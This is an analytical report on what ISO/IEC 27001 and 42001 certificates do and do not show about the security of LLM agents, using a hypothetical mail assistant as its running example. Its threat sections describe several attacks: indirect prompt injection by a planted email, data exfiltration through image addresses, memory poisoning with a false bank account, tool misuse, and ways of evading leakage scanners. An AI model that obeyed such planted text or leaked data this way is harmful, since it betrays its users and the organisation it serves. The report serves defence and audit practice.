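# Security certification and the attack surface of LLM agents

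## What a security certificate attests and how an LLM agent can be attacked

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running code or querying a database. Companies that sell agents, or use them on their own data, have to persuade customers that doing so is secure, and many of them offer a certificate as evidence. The certificate is usually for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the newer, corresponding standard for managing AI.

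Both standards cover management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation runs its security or its AI. Neither specifies what makes a product secure. A certificate's usefulness as evidence about an agent therefore depends on what the auditors examined and how much of it relates to the ways people attack agents.

### From scope to certificate

To earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company first sets a scope, which is the part of the organisation, its services and its systems that the certificate will cover. The definitions in ISO/IEC 27006-1, the rulebook for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 27001, allow a management system to cover a whole organisation or only certain functions or sections of it (ISO, 2024). A software company that sells, among other things, an assistant that reads a user's mail and can send messages may therefore include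 the assistant in the scope, or it may certify its hosting operation and leave the assistant out.

Next the company assesses the risks within that scope and decides how to treat each one. It can add a safeguard, but the same definitions also let it drop the risky activity, share the risk with another party by contract or insurance, or retain the risk "by informed choice". So the company could recognise that a malicious email might steer its assistant, judge the risk tolerable, record the decision and still conform to the standard.

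When the company decides to act on a risk, it picks controls, which ISO defines as measures that maintain or modify risk. ISO notes that controls do not always have the intended effect. The company must then compare its choices with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022, a list of 93 reference controls, to check that it has not forgotten one it needs. (ISO/IEC 42001 has its own Annex A, with 38 controls.) It records which controls it applies or excludes, and why, in a Statement of Applicability.

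Annex A is less binding than many buyers assume. HKAS's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025), in which Hong Kong's accreditation service turns ISO/IEC 27006-1 into questions for certifiers, notes that an organisation may design its own controls or take them from any source. It could hold a certificate without using any control from Annex A. This freedom is the best argument that ISO/IEC 27001 already covers agents. A company that identifies a planted email as a risk has to treat that risk, whether or not Annex A mentions such emails. But the company has to identify the risk first, and comparing its controls with Annex A can only remind it of controls on that list.

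ISO does not issue certificates. Certification bodies do, and national or regional accreditation bodies supervise them because, as ISO (2024) puts it on its page about the rules for certifiers, "to trust the certificate, one must trust the certifier". Much of the supervision concerns independence. *Checklist ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2024), from SADCAS, the accreditation service for southern Africa, covers the general rules for certifying any management system. A certifier may not conduct its clients' internal audits, and if it has done so, it must wait two years before certifying the same system. According to the IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, certifiers had until 31 March 2026 to adopt the 2024 edition of the information security rules. The corresponding rulebook for ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*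 (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they visit the company's sites to look for evidence that it does what its documents describe. They work from samples. For example, to check whether the company closes the accounts of departing staff, an auditor might pick eight names from the list of leavers and ask when each account was closed. If a company has many sites, HKAS expects the auditors to visit a representative selection, chosen partly by judgement and partly at random, plus every site that carries significant risks.

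If the certifier is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a certificate for three years. SADCAS's checklist calls for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits are smaller than the original audit, but the auditors must always look at changes to the controls and to the Statement of Applicability. A year is a long time for an agent, because its developer may replace the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions and connect new tools between audits. The auditors will review how the company managed those changes only after they have been made.

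### What the certifier vouches for

An accredited certifier vouches that the organisation runs a working management system within the stated scope. This means that the organisation assesses its risks by a method that gives comparable results when repeated, has the controls it claims to have, and has managers who review how the system performs. The audit covers more than paperwork, since HKAS's questions for stage 2 include whether the auditors determined that the declared controls are "actually implemented and effective as a whole".

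*Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (Watkins, 2024) describes a table at the back of the rulebook that suggests which Annex A controls an auditor might review by testing a system or inspecting it, and what might serve as evidence. Watkins, who co-edited the rulebook, describes the table as guidance, so an auditor may test a system but does not have to. None of HKAS's questions about stage 2 covers attempts to break in. A company can therefore pass without anyone on the audit team having attacked or even used its product.

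SADCAS's checklist requires certifiers to stop clients from using a management system certificate to imply that the certifier has certified a product, service or process, or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. A badge on the sales page for an AI assistant can easily give a buyer either impression, even when the wording beside it is correct. The certificate states its scope and the version of the Statement of Applicability, but the buyer has to ask for the Statement itself to see which controls the company chose.

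Scope also matters when a company builds on someone else's model. HKAS asks certifiers to ensure that a client's risk assessment includes its interfaces with services that lie partly outside the scope, so a certified company that rents a model over the internet cannot ignore the connection. The supplier's own certificate does not cover the customer's responsibilities. *AI Security Overview*, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists what a customer of a hosted model remains responsible for: its own application, prompts and retrieved data, the permissions it gives to tools, and the handling and monitoring of the model's output. These responsibilities include nearly everything that turns a rented model into an agent.

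American buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines a service provider's system against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and issues a report with its opinion instead of a certificate. A Type 1 report addresses the design of the controls. A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* explains that a Type 2 report also addresses whether they operated effectively, and KPMG adds that the examination assesses their operation over time and reveals deviations. A Type 2 report describes the accountants' tests and results, while an ISO certificate gives only the outcome. However, the accountants test only the controls that management described. ANS's *2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025), for example, concerns the controls that the company designed and operated to give "reasonable assurance" that it met its own service commitments. The accountants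 would not test a control against planted emails if the provider's description didn't include one.

### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds. The program around the model first assembles a context containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads the context and chooses an action, such as searching the mailbox for last week's messages. The program calls the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and chooses again, and the rounds continue until it produces a final answer or the program stops it. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this lasting state, planning and tool use among the features that separate an agent from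 a plain language model, which takes one input and returns one output.

A language model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Developers mark off the parts of the context and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the contents of a web page. But this learned preference can fail, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents it from treating a sentence in an email as an instruction.

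Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and a poorly written program passes it on for the database to execute. Programmers now send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it must treat only as data. Chu points out that a malicious server can even hide instructions in the description of a tool it offers an agent.

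Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds legitimate authority and lets an outsider misuse it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) applies the term to agents that can call tools, since injected text can replace the user's aim with the attacker's while the agent keeps acting with the user's permissions. The attacker does not need a password, and on the mail server the intrusion looks like the user's assistant reading the user's mail.

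Conventional security relies heavily on least privilege, the rule of giving a user or an agent only the permissions its task needs. The rule limits the damage an attack can do, but it is a weaker defence for an LLM agent, because an assistant whose task is to read and send mail needs permission to do both. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide an agent's authority into access to data, rights to draw inferences, rights to use tools and rights to act. They argue that ordinary access control governs only the access to data. The other three require a check at the moment of each action, in which a person or a system decides, for example, whether this message should go to this address now.

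### Four threats to a mail assistant

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions by planting them in content it reads, without ever talking to it directly. For example, an attacker sends the user an email that looks like a newsletter, with a line near the bottom telling any AI assistant to find the latest message about passwords and forward it to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the newsletter. If it treats the line as an instruction, it forwards the message, even though the user did nothing careless.

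*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the same pattern with a poisoned document and an email tool. It cites an early benchmark in which the attack success rate (the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's goal) was roughly 24% against agents built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this figure can't be applied to current products, but it shows that the attack worked often enough to be worth an attacker's time when companies began to deploy agents.

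An agent can leak data through what it writes or requests, which is called exfiltration through outputs. Suppose the company no longer lets the assistant send mail without approval. The planted text can still tell the assistant to include an image in its summary, with a web address that points to the attacker's server and ends in the text of a confidential message. When the program displays the summary, it requests the image and so sends the whole address to that server. A link also works, but the user has to click it. EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed data to be stolen through an image in this way. A review of the assistant's tools would miss this route because displaying an answer is not listed as a tool.

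In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and reuses in later sessions. For example, an attacker might email the user, claiming that a supplier has changed banks and instructing the assistant to remember the new account number. The assistant saves it. Three weeks later, long after deleting the email, the user asks for a draft payment instruction, and the assistant fills in the attacker's account. The delay makes the attack hard to trace. Chu warns that the session in which the false entry is stored and the one in which it takes effect may both look normal. The survey also reports on MINJA, an attack its developers presented in 2025, which used only ordinary queries to plant malicious entries in agents' memories, with a success rate of 98.2%. That figure counts entries planted, which cause harm only if the agent later retrieves them and acts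 on them.

Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool the agent is permitted to use, whether or not an attacker caused it. For example, the user asks the assistant to let everyone know that a meeting has moved. The assistant takes "everyone" to mean the whole address book and sends several hundred clients a message with the internal discussion still attached below. No attacker is involved, and the assistant has permission for every action it takes. *From Determinism to Delegation* lists the ordinary causes, including misreading the user's intention, choosing the wrong tool and losing context. Chu describes a subtler version, in which actions that are harmless on their own cause harm in combination. The assistant may be allowed to open a confidential file and to write to a journalist, but it should not write to the journalist right after opening the file.

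A real incident often combines these threats. An attacker can get in through injection, send data out through an image address, and use a poisoned memory to delay the attack. A control may work against only one of these steps, so a control that does nothing against injection can still prevent the leak that would have followed.

### Four kinds of gap

A certificate can fail to cover an attack for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The division below separates cases that could all be described as "the standard does not cover agents." It does not come from ISO or OWASP.

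Some weaknesses have no matching control. The clearest candidate is the shared channel, since no control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to separate the instructions a model should obey from the text it should only read. This is unsurprising, because ISO published the current edition in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) finds that every binding framework it examined was complete before agents arrived or as they were arriving. Standards bodies take years to reach agreement, while agents went from novelty to common product in about eighteen months. A determined reader could still stretch the Annex A control on secure coding to cover the shared channel, so whether a control is absent or just vague is partly a matter of judgement.

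More often, a control exists but is worded only in general terms, as with monitoring. OWASP's *Input threats* compares its own advice on monitoring AI systems with the ISO controls for logging and monitoring, and concludes that the ISO controls cover the subject fully but give no details on the patterns that attacks on AI produce. It calls the monitoring guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 complete but highly abstract. OWASP advises recording each tool call with its arguments, and each entry in an agent's memory with its source. A company that logs only sign-ins and server errors may well satisfy an auditor on the general control, but later be unable to find out which email put the false account number into the assistant's memory.

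In other cases a suitable control exists but the audit does not test whether it works. Suppose the company installs a filter to catch planted instructions in incoming mail and lists it in the Statement of Applicability. The auditor reads the policy, sees that the filter is switched on and looks at a few blocked messages from the past month. These checks are proper evidence that the filter operates, but weak evidence that it would stop an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against that particular defence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that such attackers can get past fixed defences against injection. An auditor who wanted to test further would not always have had the means, since no benchmark among the 116 papers in Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, measured attacks that unfold across sessions, as memory poisoning does.

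Finally, the system or the harm may lie outside the scope. If the software company certified only its hosting operation, its certificate is genuine but has no bearing on the mail assistant. The harm can also fall on people the management system is not mainly designed to protect. In the tool misuse example, the several hundred clients in the user's address book never chose the assistant, and some of them may now be reading things about themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas the quality management standard being prepared for the EU's AI Act concerns risk to people outside it. That contrast is too strong for ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society, but it fits ISO/IEC 27001 better. ISO's definitions for auditing that standard describe information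 security risk as the potential for threats to exploit a weakness and "thereby cause harm to an organization". Under that definition, harm to the clients counts mainly through what their complaints, lawsuits or departures would cost the company.

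## ISO/IEC 27001: how its controls apply to an agent

Most controls in Annex A are one or two sentences long. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, adds a purpose and about a page of guidance for each, but certifiers audit against ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can depart from the guidance and still pass. Because the wording is so short, a control from 2022 can apply to systems built later, but the company has to work out what the control means for those systems.

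The OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls*, part of an online guide to AI security, compares its own recommendations with ISO's. It rates the ISO 27000 series as fully covering the processes of a security programme, as long as the company takes account of three attack surfaces particular to AI: attacks during development, attacks through input, and conventional attacks on the running system. The guide's page on running systems, *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, rates ISO/IEC 27002 as covering technical controls only partly, and in abstract terms.

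### Access and privilege

Five controls govern access to information. As Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* reproduces them, 5.15 requires rules for access, 5.16 requires the company to manage identities over their full life cycle, and 5.17 covers passwords and other authentication information. Control 5.18 requires the company to grant, review, change and remove access rights under its own policy, and 8.3 requires it to restrict access to information in line with that policy. These controls are not limited to people, so a company that takes them seriously will give its mail assistant its own identity, name a person responsible for it, replace its keys regularly and delete its account when the company retires the product.

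OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* lists controls 5.15, 5.16, 5.18 and 8.3 among those that fully cover model access control, which means deciding who may query a model. The same page states, "Authentication confirms identity, not intent". A planted email gets around access control because the user who queries the model has permission to do so.

Control 8.2, on privileged access rights, applies more directly to agents. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2*, its purpose is to limit privileged access to authorised people, software components and services, which include agents. The ISO/IEC 27002 guidance, summarised in The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2*, is to grant such rights as needed and per event, at the minimum the role requires, and only to people competent to use them. The OWASP AI Exchange judges that 8.2 fully covers least privilege for models, provided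 that whoever assigns privileges to a model's autonomous decisions takes the risk of unwanted model behaviour into account.

When a manager reviews an administrator's privileged access rights under control 8.2, she asks whether he needs them and whether he is competent. An agent may summarise mail competently for months and then follow an instruction in the next newsletter, so she cannot rely much on its record. She has to ask what would happen if a stranger chose the agent's next action. But this review may never happen, because companies tend to reserve the word "privileged" for administrators. Reading and sending one's own mail is an ordinary right, so a company could reasonably leave out of its 8.2 reviews an assistant that holds that right in 400 employees' mailboxes.

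The guide's example shows what meeting the condition would involve. An assistant that summarises mail should have read-only access, and only to the mailboxes its user can reach. If it must also send the summary to someone, the user should first check the text and the list of recipients. In a stricter design, a separate component reads the messages and has no access to the mail server. An auditor could check all these measures in an afternoon, but Annex A doesn't require any of them. They also wouldn't stop every attack. Read-only access doesn't prevent data from leaking through an image URL, and the OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that checks on tool calls don't prevent misuse of tools the agent is explicitly allowed to use.

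### Suppliers and cloud services

Controls 5.19 to 5.22 require a company to manage the risks its suppliers bring, write security requirements into their contracts, examine the supply chain behind them, and review changes in what they deliver. Control 5.23 covers cloud services from purchase to exit. For the mail assistant, the main supplier is the company that hosts the model. Under these controls, the customer has good reason to ask how long the host keeps prompts and who can read them, because an agent's context often contains confidential material that is sent to the host with every request.

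Many agents search documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The OWASP AI Exchange reports that researchers have recovered about 50–70% of the words from sentence embeddings, and up to 92% of short texts exactly. Companies often treat a leak of embeddings as minor because nobody can read them directly, but the Exchange advises treating embeddings sent to an outside service as if they were the documents themselves. A supplier review under 5.19 can cover this if the reviewer knows to ask about embeddings.

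The supplier controls are written for a company that chooses its suppliers before it depends on them, but an agent can acquire new tools while it runs, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. The OWASP AI Exchange counts such tools as part of the supply chain and warns that they may be outside the company's access controls. The sender of a planted email is not a supplier and has no contract with the company. Control 5.20 requires the company and the model's host to agree on "relevant" security requirements, but a contract can satisfy it without mentioning resistance to injection.

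### Vulnerabilities, development and testing

Control 8.8 requires a company to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. Most companies do this by scanning their software for publicly listed flaws and setting a deadline for installing patches. This works for the libraries around a model, but no patch removes the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in an email. Darapaneni and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not a bug" and that the defences that work against the indirect form are architectural. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous LLM systems fail, likewise concludes that the tested defences reduce the risk only partly. Control 8.8 still applies, because "appropriate measures" could include taking a dangerous tool away from the agent, but a company cannot assess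 this weakness from a scan report that shows no overdue patches.

Controls 8.25 to 8.29 cover the secure development life cycle, security requirements, engineering principles, secure coding, and security testing. The OWASP AI Exchange rates 8.25 as fully covering the Exchange's corresponding recommendation but in too little detail, because ISO/IEC 27002 spends one page on a large subject. The Exchange also advises against a separate secure development framework for AI. The company can review and test the code that assembles prompts, calls tools and enforces policies in the same way as its other code.

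Secure coding under 8.28 works best where programmers have a known fix for a known flaw, as they do for SQL injection. For agents, the nearest equivalent is to mark untrusted text and tell the model to ignore instructions inside it, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls a partial mitigation. The engineering principles a company chooses under 8.27 therefore matter more than its coding. The same page recommends one possible principle, the "Agentic Rule of Two", under which a session should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A mail assistant has all three by design, so under the rule it needs human supervision. An auditor could check a design against this rule fairly easily, but 8.27 lets the company choose its principles.

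Control 8.29 requires a testing process but doesn't specify which tests to run. A company might send its assistant fifty emails containing planted instructions from a public collection, record that it ignored the instructions in all fifty, and have good evidence that it meets the control. One early research benchmark described in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* was much larger. It used 1,054 test cases against 30 agents, and attacks succeeded more often when the testers reinforced the planted instruction. Even a thousand fixed cases would not guarantee protection against an adaptive attack, as the OWASP AI Exchange points out.

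### Leakage, logging and change

ISO added eleven controls in 2022, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, and several are among the most useful for agents. One is 8.12, which requires measures against data leakage on systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information. Commercial products typically do this by scanning outgoing mail and uploads for recognisable patterns, such as card numbers or the word "confidential". An attacker can defeat such a scanner by getting the assistant to encode a message before placing it in an image address. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on high-performance computing clusters, describes another route. A hijacked agent with valid credentials can send data out inside its encrypted traffic to the model's host, which leakage scanners struggle to interpret. The company cannot block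 that connection without stopping the agent from working.

The OWASP AI Exchange seems too harsh in listing the filtering of sensitive model output as "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". Control 8.12, as worded, applies to systems that process sensitive information, and an assistant that displays answers drawn from private mail is such a system. But very different measures satisfy the control. A company can declare 8.12 implemented if it stops the assistant's window from loading images from unknown servers, which prevents data from leaking through image requests, or if it buys a scanner for outgoing mail, which leaves that route open.

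Logging and monitoring have the same weakness. Control 8.15 requires a company to produce, store, protect and analyse logs, and 8.16 requires it to watch for anomalous behaviour. The OWASP AI Exchange considers the two controls complete but lacking detail on the patterns of AI attacks. That detail matters because a company needs a baseline to recognise anomalous behaviour. For an employee's account, the baseline is working hours, usual locations and normal volumes of activity. An assistant reads hundreds of messages at any hour because users ask it to, so reading one more message about passwords and then making one image request would not stand out.

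The more telling signs come from comparing events. The guide suggests looking for a sensitive action straight after the agent has read outside content, tool calls that do not match the agent's stated plan, or a sudden rise in refused requests. It also recommends recording whether a person approved each action. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, investigators need the input, the model version and the settings as well as the answer. Following all of this advice would satisfy controls 8.15 and 8.16, but a company might also satisfy them without following any of it.

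Change management, under 8.32, is easier to apply to an agent. New model versions, edited prompts, added tools and altered filters are all changes to an information system, and a company can put them through the review it already uses for code. Two kinds of change can bypass that review. The host may update its model without any action by the customer, which only the general wording of 5.22 addresses. An agent with a memory also changes its own later behaviour each time it saves a note, and formally reviewing every note would be excessive. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends restricting who can write to an agent's memory, recording where each entry came from, and checking entries before they return to the context. Annex A covers these measures only indirectly, through its controls on access and logging.

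### Two controls that Annex A lacks

The OWASP AI Exchange finds no control in ISO/IEC 27002 for rate limiting, which caps how often someone can query a model. Rate limits slow attackers who need many attempts. By the guide's arithmetic, an attack that takes 10,000 queries would last about seven days at one query a minute. Rate limits do little against a single planted email that works the first time, so the omission matters less for injection than for tool misuse. An assistant limited to twenty outgoing messages an hour could not have sent several hundred clients the wrong email before someone noticed. One could try to apply control 8.6, on capacity management, to such limits, but its purpose is to keep services running.

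The other omission is the handling of anomalous input, which differs sharply from what a model normally receives. In August 2026 the guide still listed this as not covered in ISO/IEC standards. ISO and IEC have since published a standard on threats to AI, which the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), dates to 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on an independent site about the 27000 series, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. ISO therefore now offers some advice on planted instructions.

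However, ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance. It adds no controls to Annex A, and a company can earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without reading it. According to ISO27001security, it deals mainly with deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents, which leaves out an assistant that misreads "everyone". Its main effect on certification may be indirect, because after October 2026 a company will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen prompt injection.

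### A Statement of Applicability for the mail assistant

Suppose the software company from the first section includes its assistant in the scope and assesses it in good faith. The assistant reads mail, drafts replies, keeps notes and can send messages once the user approves. The company's risk register might contain these entries.

| Risk | Before treatment | Treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
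| An outsider's email steers the assistant into forwarding confidential mail | Likely, severe | Filter on incoming mail; user approves each message | Possible, severe; head of product accepts the remainder |
| An answer carries confidential text to an outside server in a link or image address | Possible, severe | Output filter; no images from unknown servers | Unlikely, severe |
| A false note in memory corrupts a later draft | Possible, moderate | Log of the source of each note; user can delete notes | Possible, moderate; head of product accepts the remainder |

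The Statement of Applicability then lists the controls. The last two columns below show what an auditor might reasonably accept for each line and what would remain unknown. These columns would not appear in the real document.

| Control | Line in the Statement | Evidence an auditor might accept | What it would fail to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.15–5.18, 8.2, 8.3 | Applies: assistant has its own identity and only its user's rights | Access policy, latest quarterly review, settings for ten accounts | What a stranger could do with those rights |
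| 5.19–5.23 | Applies: contract and yearly review for the model's host | Signed contract, the host's own certificate, review minutes | How easily planted text steers the host's model |
| 8.8 | Applies: patches within 30 days | Scan report with nothing overdue | The model's readiness to obey text in an email |
| 8.12 | Applies: filter on the assistant's output | Filter settings and three recent alerts | Whether encoded text gets through |
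| 8.15, 8.16 | Applies: central log of tool calls, with alerts | One day's log and a closed alert | Whether staff would notice one wrong message among thousands |
| 8.25–8.29 | Applies: injection tests before each release | Test plan and a report of fifty blocked emails | How the assistant fares against an email written to beat it |
| 8.32 | Applies: approval for changes to model, prompt and tools | Three change tickets with signatures | Silent updates by the host; notes the assistant saves |

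Each item of evidence shows that a routine exists and that people follow it. A company that could not produce a test report or an access review would probably be less secure than this one. The unknowns in the last column all concern what happens during an attack.

Protection against the first risk depends on the user's approval of outgoing messages. An auditor could confirm that the approval button exists and that the log records each click. The OWASP AI Exchange warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see mostly harmless requests stop reading them, and advises companies to watch for unusually high approval rates. If the log showed that users approved 99.8% of messages, most within two seconds, the safeguard would provide little protection. The auditor would already have the data to discover this, but 8.15 does not require him to calculate the approval rate.

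A buyer would learn less than the auditor, because the Statement of Applicability does not have to include the risk ratings. The buyer could read it, see every relevant control marked "applies", and not learn that the head of product had accepted a risk, rated possible and severe, that the assistant would forward confidential mail.

### The practitioners' case for existing controls

Many practitioners think the gap is exaggerated. dig8ital's *The CISO's Rosetta Stone* (2026), an article from a security consultancy, states that existing controls already cover "approximately 80%" of AI agent risk, and that companies mainly need to map those controls to new attacks. Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, from a vendor of security tools, also recommends extending existing programmes to AI, and the OWASP guide itself tends to favour this approach.

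The consultancy dig8ital gives the example of a research agent whose key can read and write an entire document store. An attacker takes over the agent with a poisoned document and can then alter sensitive board papers. The injection is new, but the damage comes from the key's excessive permissions, which an ordinary access review should have caught. The consultancy uses the control catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, which maps readily to ISO/IEC 27001. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* matches NIST's least privilege control with five controls in Annex A, including 5.15, 5.18, 8.2 and 8.3, and NIST's information flow control with several more, including 8.12.

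The figure of 80% is harder to defend. The article does not explain how it was calculated, and it cannot be derived from the tables. They list twenty OWASP threats and assign at least one NIST control to each, so a simple count would give 100% coverage. Matching a control to a threat shows that the control is relevant, but not how much of the risk it removes. For prompt injection, for example, the article lists access enforcement and boundary protection, which limit the damage. It also lists input validation, which works well when valid input can be defined in advance but does not stop a malicious email, because the email is still valid input.

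Academic reviewers are less satisfied than the practitioners. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security and LLMs, lists hostile natural-language instructions and the security of autonomous agents among three unresolved challenges, and calls for stronger safeguards specific to LLMs. Its criticism is mostly about preventing attacks, whereas the practitioners' best examples are about containing them. The practitioners are right about containment, and a company using agents should probably start with the access review it already knows how to do.

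### Whether clause 6.1 closes the gap

ISO/IEC 27001 can be defended without relying on Annex A, because the binding requirements are in the main text. Clause 6.1.2 requires the company to identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope, and clause 6.1.3 requires it to treat them with whatever controls are necessary, even if Annex A does not list them. The company must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change, such as launching an agent. On this reading, the standard covers every threat to information within the scope, including any that ISO did not know about in 2022.

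The standard's wording supports the argument more strongly than its critics usually allow. Clause 6.1.2 requires risk assessments to produce valid as well as consistent results, and control 5.7 covers collecting and analysing information about threats. OWASP has listed prompt injection as a leading risk for years, and ISO now has its own guidance on it. If a mail-reading agent is within the scope and the risk register doesn't mention planted instructions, an auditor has solid grounds to record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement.

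Some tool misuse still falls outside clause 6.1, even on a generous reading, because the clause concerns harm to information and an agent can cause other kinds of harm. If an assistant accepts a bad contract offer on a user's behalf, every record may remain confidential, accurate and available.

The larger difficulty is that clause 6.1 sets no limit on the risk a company may retain, so the head of product in the example met the requirement by signing. ISO deliberately left that limit to each company, because a hospital and a bakery should not have to tolerate the same risks. The certificate does not show how much risk a company tolerates, so a buyer has to ask. The OWASP AI Exchange contrasts rules that focus on controls, such as ISO/IEC 27001, with newer rules that focus on outcomes, such as the EU's AI Act, and advises companies to add processes that show they have reduced their risks enough.

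If the risk register omits prompt injection, the fault lies mainly with the company's risk assessment, but partly with Annex A, which contains no reminder to consider it. If the company knowingly accepts a severe risk, the standard allows that. If the company installs a filter that an attacker can beat and the auditor passes it, the weakness is in the evidence the auditor accepted.

A larger sample would hardly help an auditor judge whether an email filter works. An auditor who checks how a company handled eight departed employees learns something about the other eighty, because the company follows the same procedure for all of them. But eight blocked emails, or even eight hundred, reveal little about whether the filter will stop the next one, since an attacker will write it to differ from those already caught. Somebody has to try to get past the filter to find out whether it works.

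## ISO/IEC 42001: what managing AI adds to security

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows a buyer little about planted emails. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard about AI, adds material mainly on harm to people outside the company and on what the company should record. It adds little on how to resist an attack, because ISO wrote it for another purpose.

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, is meant to help organisations "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly". According to its introduction, AI needs separate management because AI systems may make decisions in ways nobody can explain, their behaviour comes from data instead of human-coded logic, and some keep learning and so change during use. Security appears as one concern alongside safety, fairness, transparency and data quality.

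*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for LLM applications, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a sibling of ISO/IEC 27001. Both follow ISO's common template for management systems, so a company can easily run them together. *LAAF* adds that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 and that evidence on adoption is thin, so there is little basis yet for saying whether certified companies suffer fewer incidents. However, the standard gained more official standing in March 2026, when CEN, one of the European standards organisations, approved ISO's text unchanged.

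### The case for a governance standard

The standard's defenders can fairly say that critics fault it for not doing something it was never meant to do. BSI, the British standards body, was the first certifier to hold both British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* quotes Linda Moon, BSI's director of global quality, describing the goal as "responsible, ethical and transparent use" of AI. That goal is very different from the goal of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

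The standard is strong on governance. OWASP's *General controls* rates it as fully covering an AI programme, which includes assigning responsibilities and analysing both attacks on AI and the harm AI may do to others.

Good governance also helps security directly. Suppose the sales department has connected an assistant to a shared mailbox using one employee's password. The security team can't protect the assistant because it doesn't know the assistant exists, and an access review would show only the employee. OWASP includes an inventory of current AI use in the bare minimum any company should start with. A company that applies ISO/IEC 42001 seriously will probably find the assistant and put somebody in charge of it.

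### Thirty-eight controls under nine objectives

Annex A groups its controls under objectives numbered A.2 to A.10. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A controls list* and similar guides summarise them, and the last column of the table below shows how they apply to the company that sells the mail assistant.

| Objective | Controls | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy that fits its other policies, including the one on security |
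| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Named roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A record of the data, tools, computers and people the assistant depends on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | An assessment of what the assistant may do to people and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Processes for design, testing, release, monitoring and logging |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Rules on the origin, quality and preparation of data |
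| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, and a plan for telling users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Goals and processes for responsible use within the intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | A division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

None of the nine objectives is security. As under ISO/IEC 27001, a company chooses which controls to apply, but *ISO 42001 Controls* (Jain, 2026) warns that companies often mistake the annex for a checklist. Clause 6.1.3 also requires the company to identify any further controls it needs to address its risks.

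The Statement of Applicability may be more useful to a buyer under ISO/IEC 42001 than under ISO/IEC 27001. A note to the newer standard's definition of the document calls for it to reflect all identified risks as well as the controls. A buyer who obtained it could check whether it lists planted emails as a risk. But clause 6.1.3 mentions only the controls and the reasons for including or excluding them, so some companies will probably leave the risks out.

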